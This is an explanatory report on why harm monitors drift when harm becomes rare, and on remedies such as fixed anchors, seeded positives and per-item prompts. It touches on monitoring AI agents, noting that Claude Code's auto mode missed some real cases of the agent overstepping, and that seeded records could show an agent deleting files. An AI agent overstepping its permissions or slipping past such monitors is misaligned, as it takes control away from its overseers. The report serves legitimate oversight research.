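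Detecting a shift takes fewer items with scores than with yes-or-no verdicts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, the average mark changed, by between 19 and 133 points. Re-marking 20 essays would detect four of these changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. When running a probe set for harm, evaluators should record the monitor's score if it gives one. A monitor that gives only yes-or-no verdicts will need a larger probe set.

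The essay study also illustrates why agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for this test. All 12 judges' marks correlated similarly with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average marks differed by up to 219 points. A correlation doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every mark by the same amount.

### Locating the boundary

If the probe items have severity ratings, a team can find out how the monitor's judgments have changed as well as whether they have. Someone has to rate the items once, at the beginning, and those ratings must then stay fixed. For each period, the team fits the curve

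P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b))),

where s is an item's severity from 0 to 1. The boundary b is the severity at which the monitor flags half of the items, and a measures how sharply it separates items on either side. The table shows how a lower boundary differs from noisier judgment.

| Monitor | b | a | Flags at severity 0.4 | Flags at severity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 20 | 12% | 88% |
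| Lower boundary | 0.35 | 20 | 73% | 99% |
| Noisier judgment | 0.50 | 5 | 38% | 62% |

A noisier monitor flags more mild items and fewer severe ones. When most items are mild, its total flags rise, much as they would if its threshold for harm had dropped. A tired or careless reviewer could therefore appear to have widened their concept of harm. Only the verdicts on severe items would distinguish the two, because a noisier reviewer misses more of them.

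Large review teams have a further problem, because each reviewer sees different items. A reviewer who flags a lot may be quick to see harm or may simply have had a bad batch. Exam boards face the same difficulty with their markers, and the many-facet Rasch model is a common way to deal with it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to people and LLMs rating hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, mostly on five-step scales. For comment n, question i, rater j and answer k, the model is

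ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

The left side compares the chance of one answer with the chance of the next milder one. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to agree with the question, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching a particular step on the scale. α is the rater's severity, and here a higher α makes the rater *less* likely to choose the more hateful answer.

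Widening would therefore appear as a falling α. A drop of 0.7 doubles the odds of the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, so a 20% chance becomes about 33%. The sign is easy to get wrong because higher "severity" usually means that a rater finds more fault, as it does in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits a similar model to ratings of summaries.

Standard versions of the model have only one α per rater, so to track drift a team would estimate a separate α for each rater in each period. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the assumption that severity doesn't depend on the order in which raters see things, since raters may change during an assessment and react to what they rated earlier.

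Even a model with separate periods needs some comments that appear in both. Lowering every rater's α by 0.7 has the same effect on the predicted answers as raising every comment's θ by 0.7. If all the comments are new and the whole team has drifted together, the model can't distinguish wider judgment by the raters from more hateful comments. Repeating some comments, with their θ values fixed, resolves the ambiguity.

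Sachdeva and Boudol compared LLMs with people in this way, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed θ and δ at the values estimated from the human answers. All nine main LLMs had a lower α than the median person, so they rated comments as hateful more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher α (r = 0.52). A company that replaced its judge with a more capable one might therefore see fewer flags on an unchanged stream.

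A single α per rater can also hide changes in opposite directions. The LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly less ready to say that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Most also applied different standards to comments about different groups. A moderation team would need to check each type of harm separately. It would also need to keep the form the same, because reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. Sachdeva and Boudol compared raters at one point in time, so their results do not show whether any rater drifts.

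### Other reasons for a moving boundary

A lower b or α is evidence that the boundary has moved, but not that rarity moved it. If the monitor is an LLM judge, a team can narrow down the cause by having it judge each old item twice, once alone in a fixed prompt and once among current items.

| What has changed | Old items judged alone | Old items judged in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| The judge compares items with their neighbours | Same verdicts | Different verdicts |
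| The team has changed the policy | Different verdicts | Different verdicts |
| The provider has updated the model | Different verdicts | Different verdicts |
| The remaining harms are subtler | Same verdicts | Same verdicts |
| Attackers have learned to hide harm | Same verdicts | Same verdicts |

Policy changes are the easiest to identify if the team keeps a dated record of them. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked nearly all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign questions and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced diverted biology queries by about 85% in testing. A probe set of harmless biology questions would have shown a large narrowing, as Anthropic intended.

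Policy changes can also coincide with changes in enforcement. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and that removals of hateful posts then fell significantly. But Meta had also limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. The total number of removals doesn't show how much of the fall came from the narrower rule and how much came from less searching.

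Provider updates are harder to notice because the customer may not have changed anything. Sunkavalli checked for them by having every judge re-mark the same 12 essays three times during the study, with random variation in the answers turned off. The check revealed that one provider had withdrawn a model partway through. It could also reveal a less obvious change if a supposedly unchanged model began to give different marks.

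When harms become subtler, a monitor can seem to have widened its concept of harm even if its boundary is fixed. If platforms remove open threats first, more of the remaining abuse consists of hints and insults, and the average flagged post becomes milder. A manager who reads only flagged posts might conclude that reviewers have become oversensitive. Having the reviewers judge old posts again would show that their standard has not changed.

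Attackers create a different problem because, as Anthropic notes in its account of the biology safeguards, skilled actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A monitor with a fixed boundary then misses more harm, though its verdicts on old items stay the same. If the team responds by lowering the threshold, the monitor does widen, but for a good reason. The team can measure this widening with old probe items, but needs examples of the new attacks to judge whether it was worthwhile.

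### When the words themselves change

The meaning of harm words can also shift across a whole society, which the psychologist Nick Haslam named "concept creep" in 2016. Words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" can come to cover new kinds of harm (horizontal creep) or less intense harm (vertical creep). Vertical creep is closer to what happened when the students in Levari's study began to reject milder research proposals.

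Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, list three proposed causes of concept creep. People may have become more sensitive to harm, harm may have become less common, or campaigners may have deliberately stretched the concepts. They cite Levari's experiments for the second cause. Rarity could therefore be one cause of concept creep, rather than a completely separate explanation.

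Baes and colleagues measure both kinds of creep in large collections of text. For horizontal creep, they use a language model to turn each sentence containing a word into a list of numbers, then calculate the average difference between the sentences. A rising average means that writers use the word in more varied contexts. For vertical creep, they average the emotional arousal ratings of the words within five places of the word. They also count how often an adjective such as "severe" comes before it, since writers may need to add one once the word alone has become weaker.

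The evidence is stronger for horizontal creep than for vertical creep. Baes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" broadened within academic psychology, while tests of vertical creep gave mixed results for words such as "anxiety", "grief" and "trauma". None of these text studies alone can separate the effect of falling prevalence from the effects of the other two proposed causes, because all three may have changed over the same decades.

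Changes this slow are unlikely to explain a boundary that moves within a few months. They matter more for a platform that compares its current reviewers with those of ten years ago. They could also make new reviewers disagree with a frozen LLM judge, which keeps whatever meaning of "bullying" it learned from its training text. If people's use of the word broadens, the judge will seem too lenient to them even though it has not changed.

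A control group that keeps the old mix of items, like the one in Levari's dot study, can separate the effect of rarity from the effect of slow changes in language, because wider use of harm words should affect both groups equally.

### What companies publish

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave its first worldwide figures for enforcement precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. That error rate is much lower mainly because it is a share of everything people posted rather than of what Meta removed.

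Steady precision would be some evidence against widening if an independent standard determined which removals counted as mistakes. But if Meta's reviewers and automated systems came to share a wider concept of harm, they would agree on the extra removals, and precision would stay the same. Meta reported that false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025. Widening could cause this, but so could more enforcement or a faulty rule.

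Meta's prevalence reports contain a clearer case of a changed standard. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples (quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*). Reviewers had therefore begun to count more content as violating, perhaps because their concept of harm had widened or because they had become better at finding real violations. Meta's explanation involves training rather than the rarity of harm. Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence in future reports, which will make old and new figures harder to compare.

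OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.03% contain signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable. It reported that undesired answers in these areas had fallen by 65–80%, but it judged the answers by its own detailed definitions, which it continues to refine.

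Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system for blocking dangerous requests refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These rates come from different classifiers, so they can't be used to tell whether either one drifted. Both rates also include correct refusals as well as false alarms.

More detailed figures exist for auto mode, which checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate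 is more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points. But if only 0.01% of actions were harmful, that margin would be 12 times the base rate, and a Rogan–Gladen correction would be useless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that does follow judgments over time. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

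The people's results look like narrowing or inattention and fit the low-prevalence effect better than prevalence-induced concept change. However, dangerous commands were equally rare throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of session length rather than a falling base rate. Auto mode's flat rate is good evidence that it does not start to miss obvious danger in long sessions, but it is not evidence about widening, because a monitor can keep blocking every obvious danger while blocking more and more harmless actions. Repeating the experiment with borderline commands, planted early in some sessions and late in others, would show whether auto mode's boundary moves over a session.

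## Fixed anchors, seeded positives and other remedies

The students in Levari's study widened their category of blue even when they were warned that blue dots would become rare, probably because the warning did not change which dots they had just seen. A remedy has to act on the cause of the widening, which differs between a human reviewer, a classifier with a review quota and an LLM judge that reads 25 comments at once.

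Anchors give a judge something fixed to compare each item with, such as a written rule or a graded example. Seeded positives are known harmful items that a team plants in the stream so that the judge keeps seeing harmful items even when real harm has become rare. Most direct tests of these remedies used human judges, and the tests of seeding measured missed targets rather than whether the judge's concept widened.

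### Written rules and examples

Lyu and colleagues' experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes included a small test of written definitions. Before the task, participants read descriptions of "Bouba" and "Kiki", saw examples of each and practised on ten shapes. Those who started without feedback still widened "Bouba" as rounded shapes became rare. In control experiments, including or omitting example items also made no difference to how participants' criterion shifted.

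The examples may have helped so little because none were close to the dividing line. On the ten-step scale from bumpy to rounded, they came from steps 1, 3, 8 and 10, while the line lay between 5 and 6. Someone could agree with all four and still put the line anywhere between 3 and 8. A guideline that illustrates hate speech with a death threat and acceptable speech with a recipe leaves the same gap. Examples from just either side of the line would constrain reviewers more. If reviewers also saw these examples beside every item, they could compare each new case with them rather than with the last few cases. Lyu's shape experiment did not test either change.

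People also read the same rules differently. Temkit had five annotators independently sort the 63 test items for the LLM judges into clearly good, borderline and clearly bad. All five agreed on only 41% of the items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.62 for forum comments and 0.28 for code. But when Temkit relabelled the items a week later without looking at the first labels, 60 of the 63 stayed in the same category, and the other three moved between "borderline" and "clear". Keeping one reviewer consistent over time is therefore a separate goal from getting reviewers to agree.

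A team can easily give an LLM judge a rule or reference answer with every item, but this doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. One of Xie and Alanwar's models marked the same student answer correct, then partly correct, then correct again, even though the one-sentence reference answer said almost the same thing. When the written policy changed, the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. A team can check whether its rule anchors the judge by changing the rule on a test set. If the verdicts stay the same, something other than the rule is keeping the boundary fixed.

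Even an anchor that works can preserve a mistake. Two of the practitioners Shankar and colleagues watched later relaxed a rule they had come to see as too strict. Anchoring to a graded example from the first hour would have kept the old rule in place. Teams therefore need a way to revise anchors and keep a dated record of each revision, so that they can tell deliberate changes to the standard from unnoticed drift.

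### Scales, rankings and rule-based rewards

Asking for a score on a fixed scale may not stop people from comparing items with one another. Range-frequency theory predicts that people use a rating scale according to the items they have seen, so a rating of "4 out of 5" could drift as easily as a "yes". For reward models, absolute labels fix the zero point that comparisons leave open, but that point is only as stable as the labelers' standards.

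Two experiments on visual search suggest that rarity affects the yes-or-no decision more than the ability to pick out the best candidate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This method alone wouldn't work for screening baggage, because people have to choose something from every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore also asked whether the chosen item was a target, and the effect returned.

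A moderation team could similarly ask reviewers to rank items and then set the cut-off by a separate rule. That rule would have to not depend on the mix of items in the stream. A fixed quota, for example, would lower the cut-off as harmful items became rarer.

Rule-based rewards apply a similar idea to training. A developer writes narrow statements, such as "the answer gives usable instructions for the harmful task" or "the answer lectures the user". A language model decides whether each statement is true of an answer, and fixed weights combine the results into a reward. This replaces a reward learned from raters' choices between whole answers.

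Two harmless answers that satisfy the same rules then get the same reward, so adding another warning doesn't raise a chatbot's reward. In the earlier hedging example, the gap that grew each round would stay at zero. A developer can also subtract points for needless refusals.

But someone still has to define "usable", and the language model that applies the rule has its own boundary for what counts. If it grades many answers in one prompt, the other answers could shift its verdicts, as they do for other LLM judges. The rules also don't cover any harm their writers didn't think of. The idea that rule-based rewards would remedy widening is inferred from how they work. A proper test would have the grader score the same borderline answers in every round of training.

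### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags as screeners inspect them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system had added a fake one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If it hadn't, staff examine the bag further.

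In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. The screeners also faced covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test.

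Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than on projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones. Seeded positives are therefore more reliable for comparing screeners, or for detecting whether a team is getting worse, than for estimating how much harm gets through.

Even comparing screeners takes many seeds. It took about 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for someone, and this took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the half-year. The number rose because most screeners came to score near the top, which left little difference between them to measure. They may have become better at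 the job or come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its library of about 1,000 images each year, but the data did not show which explanation was right.

It is less clear how much the projections improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at airports without it. They also report that screeners said it made the work more engaging. But performance data from these systems are classified, so outsiders can't easily check the detection rates.

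Buser and colleagues also lacked a good measure of false alarms. The system they studied recorded only the total number of rejected bags that had no projected threat, and many of those bags contained too much liquid or electronics that passengers hadn't taken out. So we can't tell from their data whether a screener caught more projected threats by searching better or by stopping more bags.

A screener who only ever sees projected threats may also get into the habit of assuming that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. A moderator who learns that a suspicious post "was not a test" could make the same mistake.

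### Bursts of frequent targets

Another approach concentrates the extra targets in short blocks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe's group had people search 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays without feedback, only 2% of which contained a weapon. The researchers interspersed these with ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a weapon, and told people after each of those bags whether they had been right. With these blocks included, people missed no larger a share of the weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common.

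The bursts were the only one of seven remedies tried in those experiments that helped people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs didn't help. But the bursts made people say "yes" more readily to everything, so false alarms rose too and d′ stayed about the same. They also added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000.

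In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested bursts on newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners inspected five sets of bags, with guns, knives and bombs common only in the fourth. The screeners detected more threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Chen and Howe add that the screeners' d′ rose as well as their willingness to say "yes", and that a study of cervical cancer screening staff found the same. Bursts may therefore help people with professional training more than volunteers.

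Chen and Howe cite evidence that the benefit of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials, so a reviewer with 1,000 items to read would need bursts throughout the day.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that people estimate how common targets are from the blocks with feedback and keep that estimate afterwards. False feedback can change the estimate without adding targets. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) report that participants who got feedback exaggerating their misses found more targets but also made more false alarms.

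False feedback deceives moderators and, worse, might teach them a wider definition of harm. Telling a moderator that a correct "harmless" verdict was a miss amounts to saying that a harmless post is harmful. A person searching for a letter T, by contrast, still knows what a T looks like after false feedback.

### Better searching or a looser criterion?

Becker and colleagues spread their seeded positives throughout the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, one version of the task also included 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. This raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A single block of frequent targets halfway through the task worked about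 as well.

Seeding helped people find only targets like the seeds. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every seed contained the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other. Wolfe's group found something similar in 2007, when showing people water bottles frequently did not help them find a rare gun. A moderation team that seeds only violent threats should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at finding scams.

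In the third experiment, 32 people found 75.6% of targets with seeds, up from 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that they found more because they looked first at shapes that resembled the more common seed, and so less often missed a target by never looking at it. They looked at about as many items as they did without seeds, and were no less likely to look straight at a target and dismiss it.

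This mechanism would matter most for long records, where someone who has recently seen seeded cases of an AI agent deleting files might check the deletion commands first.

Chen and Howe found a less welcome effect when they compared a breast-screening service's double reading with a system in which one person reads each image and the time saved is used to read seeded positives. The seeds raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 seeds for every 100 real images. Readers knew about the seeds, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and they received feedback only on the seeds.

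With letters as targets, the seeds probably raised both hits and false alarms. In a second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours, and false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. The readers had become readier to say "yes" but no better at telling targets from other shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each condition had only 13 or 14 first readers, and the two systems differed in how a second person checked the flags, so the seeds may not account for the entire rise.

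The studies' different targets help to reconcile their results. A T and an L are easy to tell apart, so Becker's students would have made few false alarms even if their criterion had loosened. Blurred discs are ambiguous, as are most borderline posts. A team that seeds a moderation queue should therefore expect some extra false alarms and measure them.

### What it costs to seed a queue

Suppose a queue of 1,000 items contains one true harm. Adding n seeded positives raises the harmful share to (1 + n)/(1,000 + n). Reaching 10% takes 110 seeded positives, which gives reviewers 11% more items to read.

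The team can also use the seeds to measure how much the reviewers catch. If reviewers flag 90% of the 110 seeds, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/110), or about three percentage points, so their true sensitivity to seeds is probably between 84% and 96%. Without seeds, the team would need about 110,000 items to collect 110 real harms.

Correcting a boundary that has already widened could take far more seeds. In the earlier range-frequency example with equal weight on range and rank, the boundary was 0.50 when half of the items were in the upper half of the severity scale. If only 0.1% of items were there, it would be 0.33. The table shows how far the boundary would move back toward 0.50 if seeds were spread evenly over the upper half.

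| Harmful share after seeding | Seeds per 1,000 items | Standard error at 90% sensitivity | Predicted boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 6.9 points | 0.34 |
| 5% | 52 | 4.2 points | 0.34 |
| 10% | 110 | 2.9 points | 0.36 |
| 25% | 332 | 1.6 points | 0.40 |
| 50% | 998 | 0.9 points | 0.50 |

By this model, 110 seeds are enough for a useful estimate of sensitivity but undo only about a seventh of the widening. Seeds more severe than anything else in the queue might undo more, since Levari found that extending the range shrank or removed the effect, but they would also expose reviewers to more disturbing material.

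Extra false alarms could be a bigger drawback than the reading time. If seeds bring the criterion of the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2 back from 1.72 to 1.0, the reviewer's chance of catching the one true harm rises from 61% to 84%, but the reviewer also wrongly flags about 116 more of the 999 harmless items. That is about 500 extra false alarms for each additional harm caught, which may be acceptable when the harm is a bomb plot but not when it is an insult.

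### Seeds with and without feedback

Whether seeded positives make a reviewer flag more or fewer items probably depends on how the reviewer's judgment had shifted and on what the reviewer learns afterwards. If the reviewer's concept of harm has widened through comparing each item with recent ones, frequent severe items should make borderline ones look milder. Levari's fifth study found this effect when blue dots became common. If the reviewer has become too reluctant to flag because harm seems rare, the same seeds should lead to more flagging.

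In live work, reviewers can rarely learn the right answer for every item. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check fake IDs, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the truth were already known. People's criterion in the study shifted when they received feedback on an unbalanced mix, so its data don't support feedback as a cure for missing rare fakes. Teams can give some feedback by using seeds, because they know the answer for each one.

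However, feedback on seeds alone is one-sided. Every seed is harmful, so reviewers can learn only about their misses. This should push reviewers to flag more, even those who already flag too much. Threat image projection is less one-sided, because a screener who stops a harmless bag usually finds out when staff examine it.

| What reviewers learn | If they had widened | If they were too strict | Basis |
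|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably stricter | More harms found of the seeded kind | Levari's fifth study and Becker's fourth experiment |
| Answers on harmful seeds only | Possibly looser still | Looser | Chen and Howe's experiments and error tracking |
| Answers on harmful and harmless seeds | Closer to the team's line | Looser if half of the seeds are harmful | Lyu's dots and Wolfe's bursts |
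| Answers on every item | Closer to the team's line | Less strict than without seeds | Lyu's dots, and inference |

The first row has the best direct support for strict reviewers. In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 43 people feedback on the seeds and made the seeds look like any other display for another 38. Seeding helped both groups find more of the frequently seeded target, and feedback didn't significantly change the size of the benefit. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people without it missed about 30% of the seeds, and unnoticed seeds can't make targets seem more common.

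The third row is the safest choice for a team worried about widening. It needs both harmful seeds and harmless seeds that look suspicious, with answers the team has settled in advance. Because this combines a seed with an anchor, it has the same weakness as an anchor, which is that reviewers will learn the team's threshold for harm even if that threshold is wrong.

### Seeds for automated monitors

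Seeded positives can measure the performance of a frozen classifier that scores items one at a time, but they can't change its scores. They should not count toward any review quota. If staff review the top 1% of a queue of 1,110 items, obvious seeded positives could fill all 11 places.

Using only harmful seeds can also mislead a team. When the monitor in the opening case lowered its criterion, it caught slightly more of the harm, but its false alarms more than doubled. A team that tracked only harmful seeds would have seen the improvement and missed the false alarms. Borderline harmless seeds would have revealed the widening. Some airport systems similarly show screeners complete images of stored bags, some without any threat, so that the airport can measure false alarms too.

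When an LLM judge reads many items together, the seeded positives are part of the context in which it judges the real items. If seeding raises the share of harmful items to 10%, a batch of 25 would contain two or three harmful items instead of usually none, which could shift the verdicts on real items in either direction.

Balancing the context doesn't restore the verdict the judge would give an item alone. For teams that must judge items in one conversation, Temkit recommends mixing items likely to get "yes" with items likely to get "no". But in Temkit's tests, an evenly split history shifted verdicts almost as much as a history of mostly "no". Spreading the seeds out may not help either, because five lopsided turns had the same effect wherever Temkit put them in a 50-turn conversation.

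Giving each item its own prompt avoids the problem. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items, and note that caching the shared instructions avoids most of the extra computation, because the model processes them only once. Engineers can also restrict the model's attention so that each verdict depends only on the instructions and its own item. They can then use seeded positives to measure the judge without affecting its verdicts on other items.

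If the team leaves the seeds in the training data, a retrained classifier can start flagging more ambiguous items. In the queue above, the true odds of harm are 1 to 999. Adding 110 seeds labelled harmful raises the odds in the training data to 111 to 999. If the seeds resemble real harm, an ambiguous item with a 1% chance of being harmful will get a score of about 53%, and a team that flags everything above 50% will flag it. Leaving out the seeds, or correcting the scores for the true base rate, prevents this widening.

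Well-made seeds can also spare a team from making up its harmful training examples with milder cases when real ones run short.

### Seeds that give themselves away

Seeding measures the wrong skill if the judge can recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 projected images from a European airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. They estimated that this flaw raised the detection rate for those images by 6.5 percentage points. Because most images didn't have it, removing it would have lowered the airport's overall detection rate by only about one point.

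The choice of bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered baggage, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. The equivalent mistake with text is to plant a blunt threat in an otherwise empty message when the real danger is a single harmful step in the middle of a long agent record.

Text seeds written by a language model may also share a style that distinguishes them from real harms. A team can check by having the same model write harmless items in that style and adding them to the stream. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to the style. The team could also train a small classifier to tell seeds from real harms. If the classifier separates them easily, a monitor retrained on the seeds could rely on the same differences and do well on seeds while missing real harm.

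Real past cases avoid the problem of style, but reviewers may remember them, and they represent only the harms that someone caught. Staff could also send harmful requests through the ordinary product, as an online version of the airports' covert tests. This would test every step between the user and the reviewer, including any filter that discards items before a person sees them.

### Remedies compared

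No remedy in the table acts on every cause of a moving boundary, and some that reduce misses would make widening worse.

| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and clear examples | Lack of a shared standard | Did not stop people widening "Bouba"; LLM judges often kept to their training | May preserve a mistaken definition |
| Borderline examples beside every item | Comparison with recent items | Inference only | Slower review, longer prompts |
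| Rule-based rewards | Forced choices between near-equal answers | Inference from how the rewards work | Gaps in the rules; the grader has its own boundary |
| Hidden seeds | Harm that seems too rare | More rare letters found, without more false alarms | 110 seeds per 1,000 items to reach 10% |
| Seeds with feedback on seeds only | Excessive strictness | False alarms nearly tripled with realistic targets | Could worsen widening |
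| Bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Excessive strictness | More rare weapons found by volunteers and new screeners | 40% more items in the 2007 study; more false alarms |
| False feedback about misses | Excessive strictness | More targets found, more false alarms | Deception; may teach a wider concept |
| More extreme items | Comparison with the range seen | Shrank or removed widening in Levari's experiments | Exposure to worse material |
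| One item per prompt | Context shared between items | Removes the influence of other items by design | More computing, less with caching |
| Correction for the true base rate | Wrong base rate learned in training | Improved accuracy on artificial data | Needs a good estimate of a rare harm |
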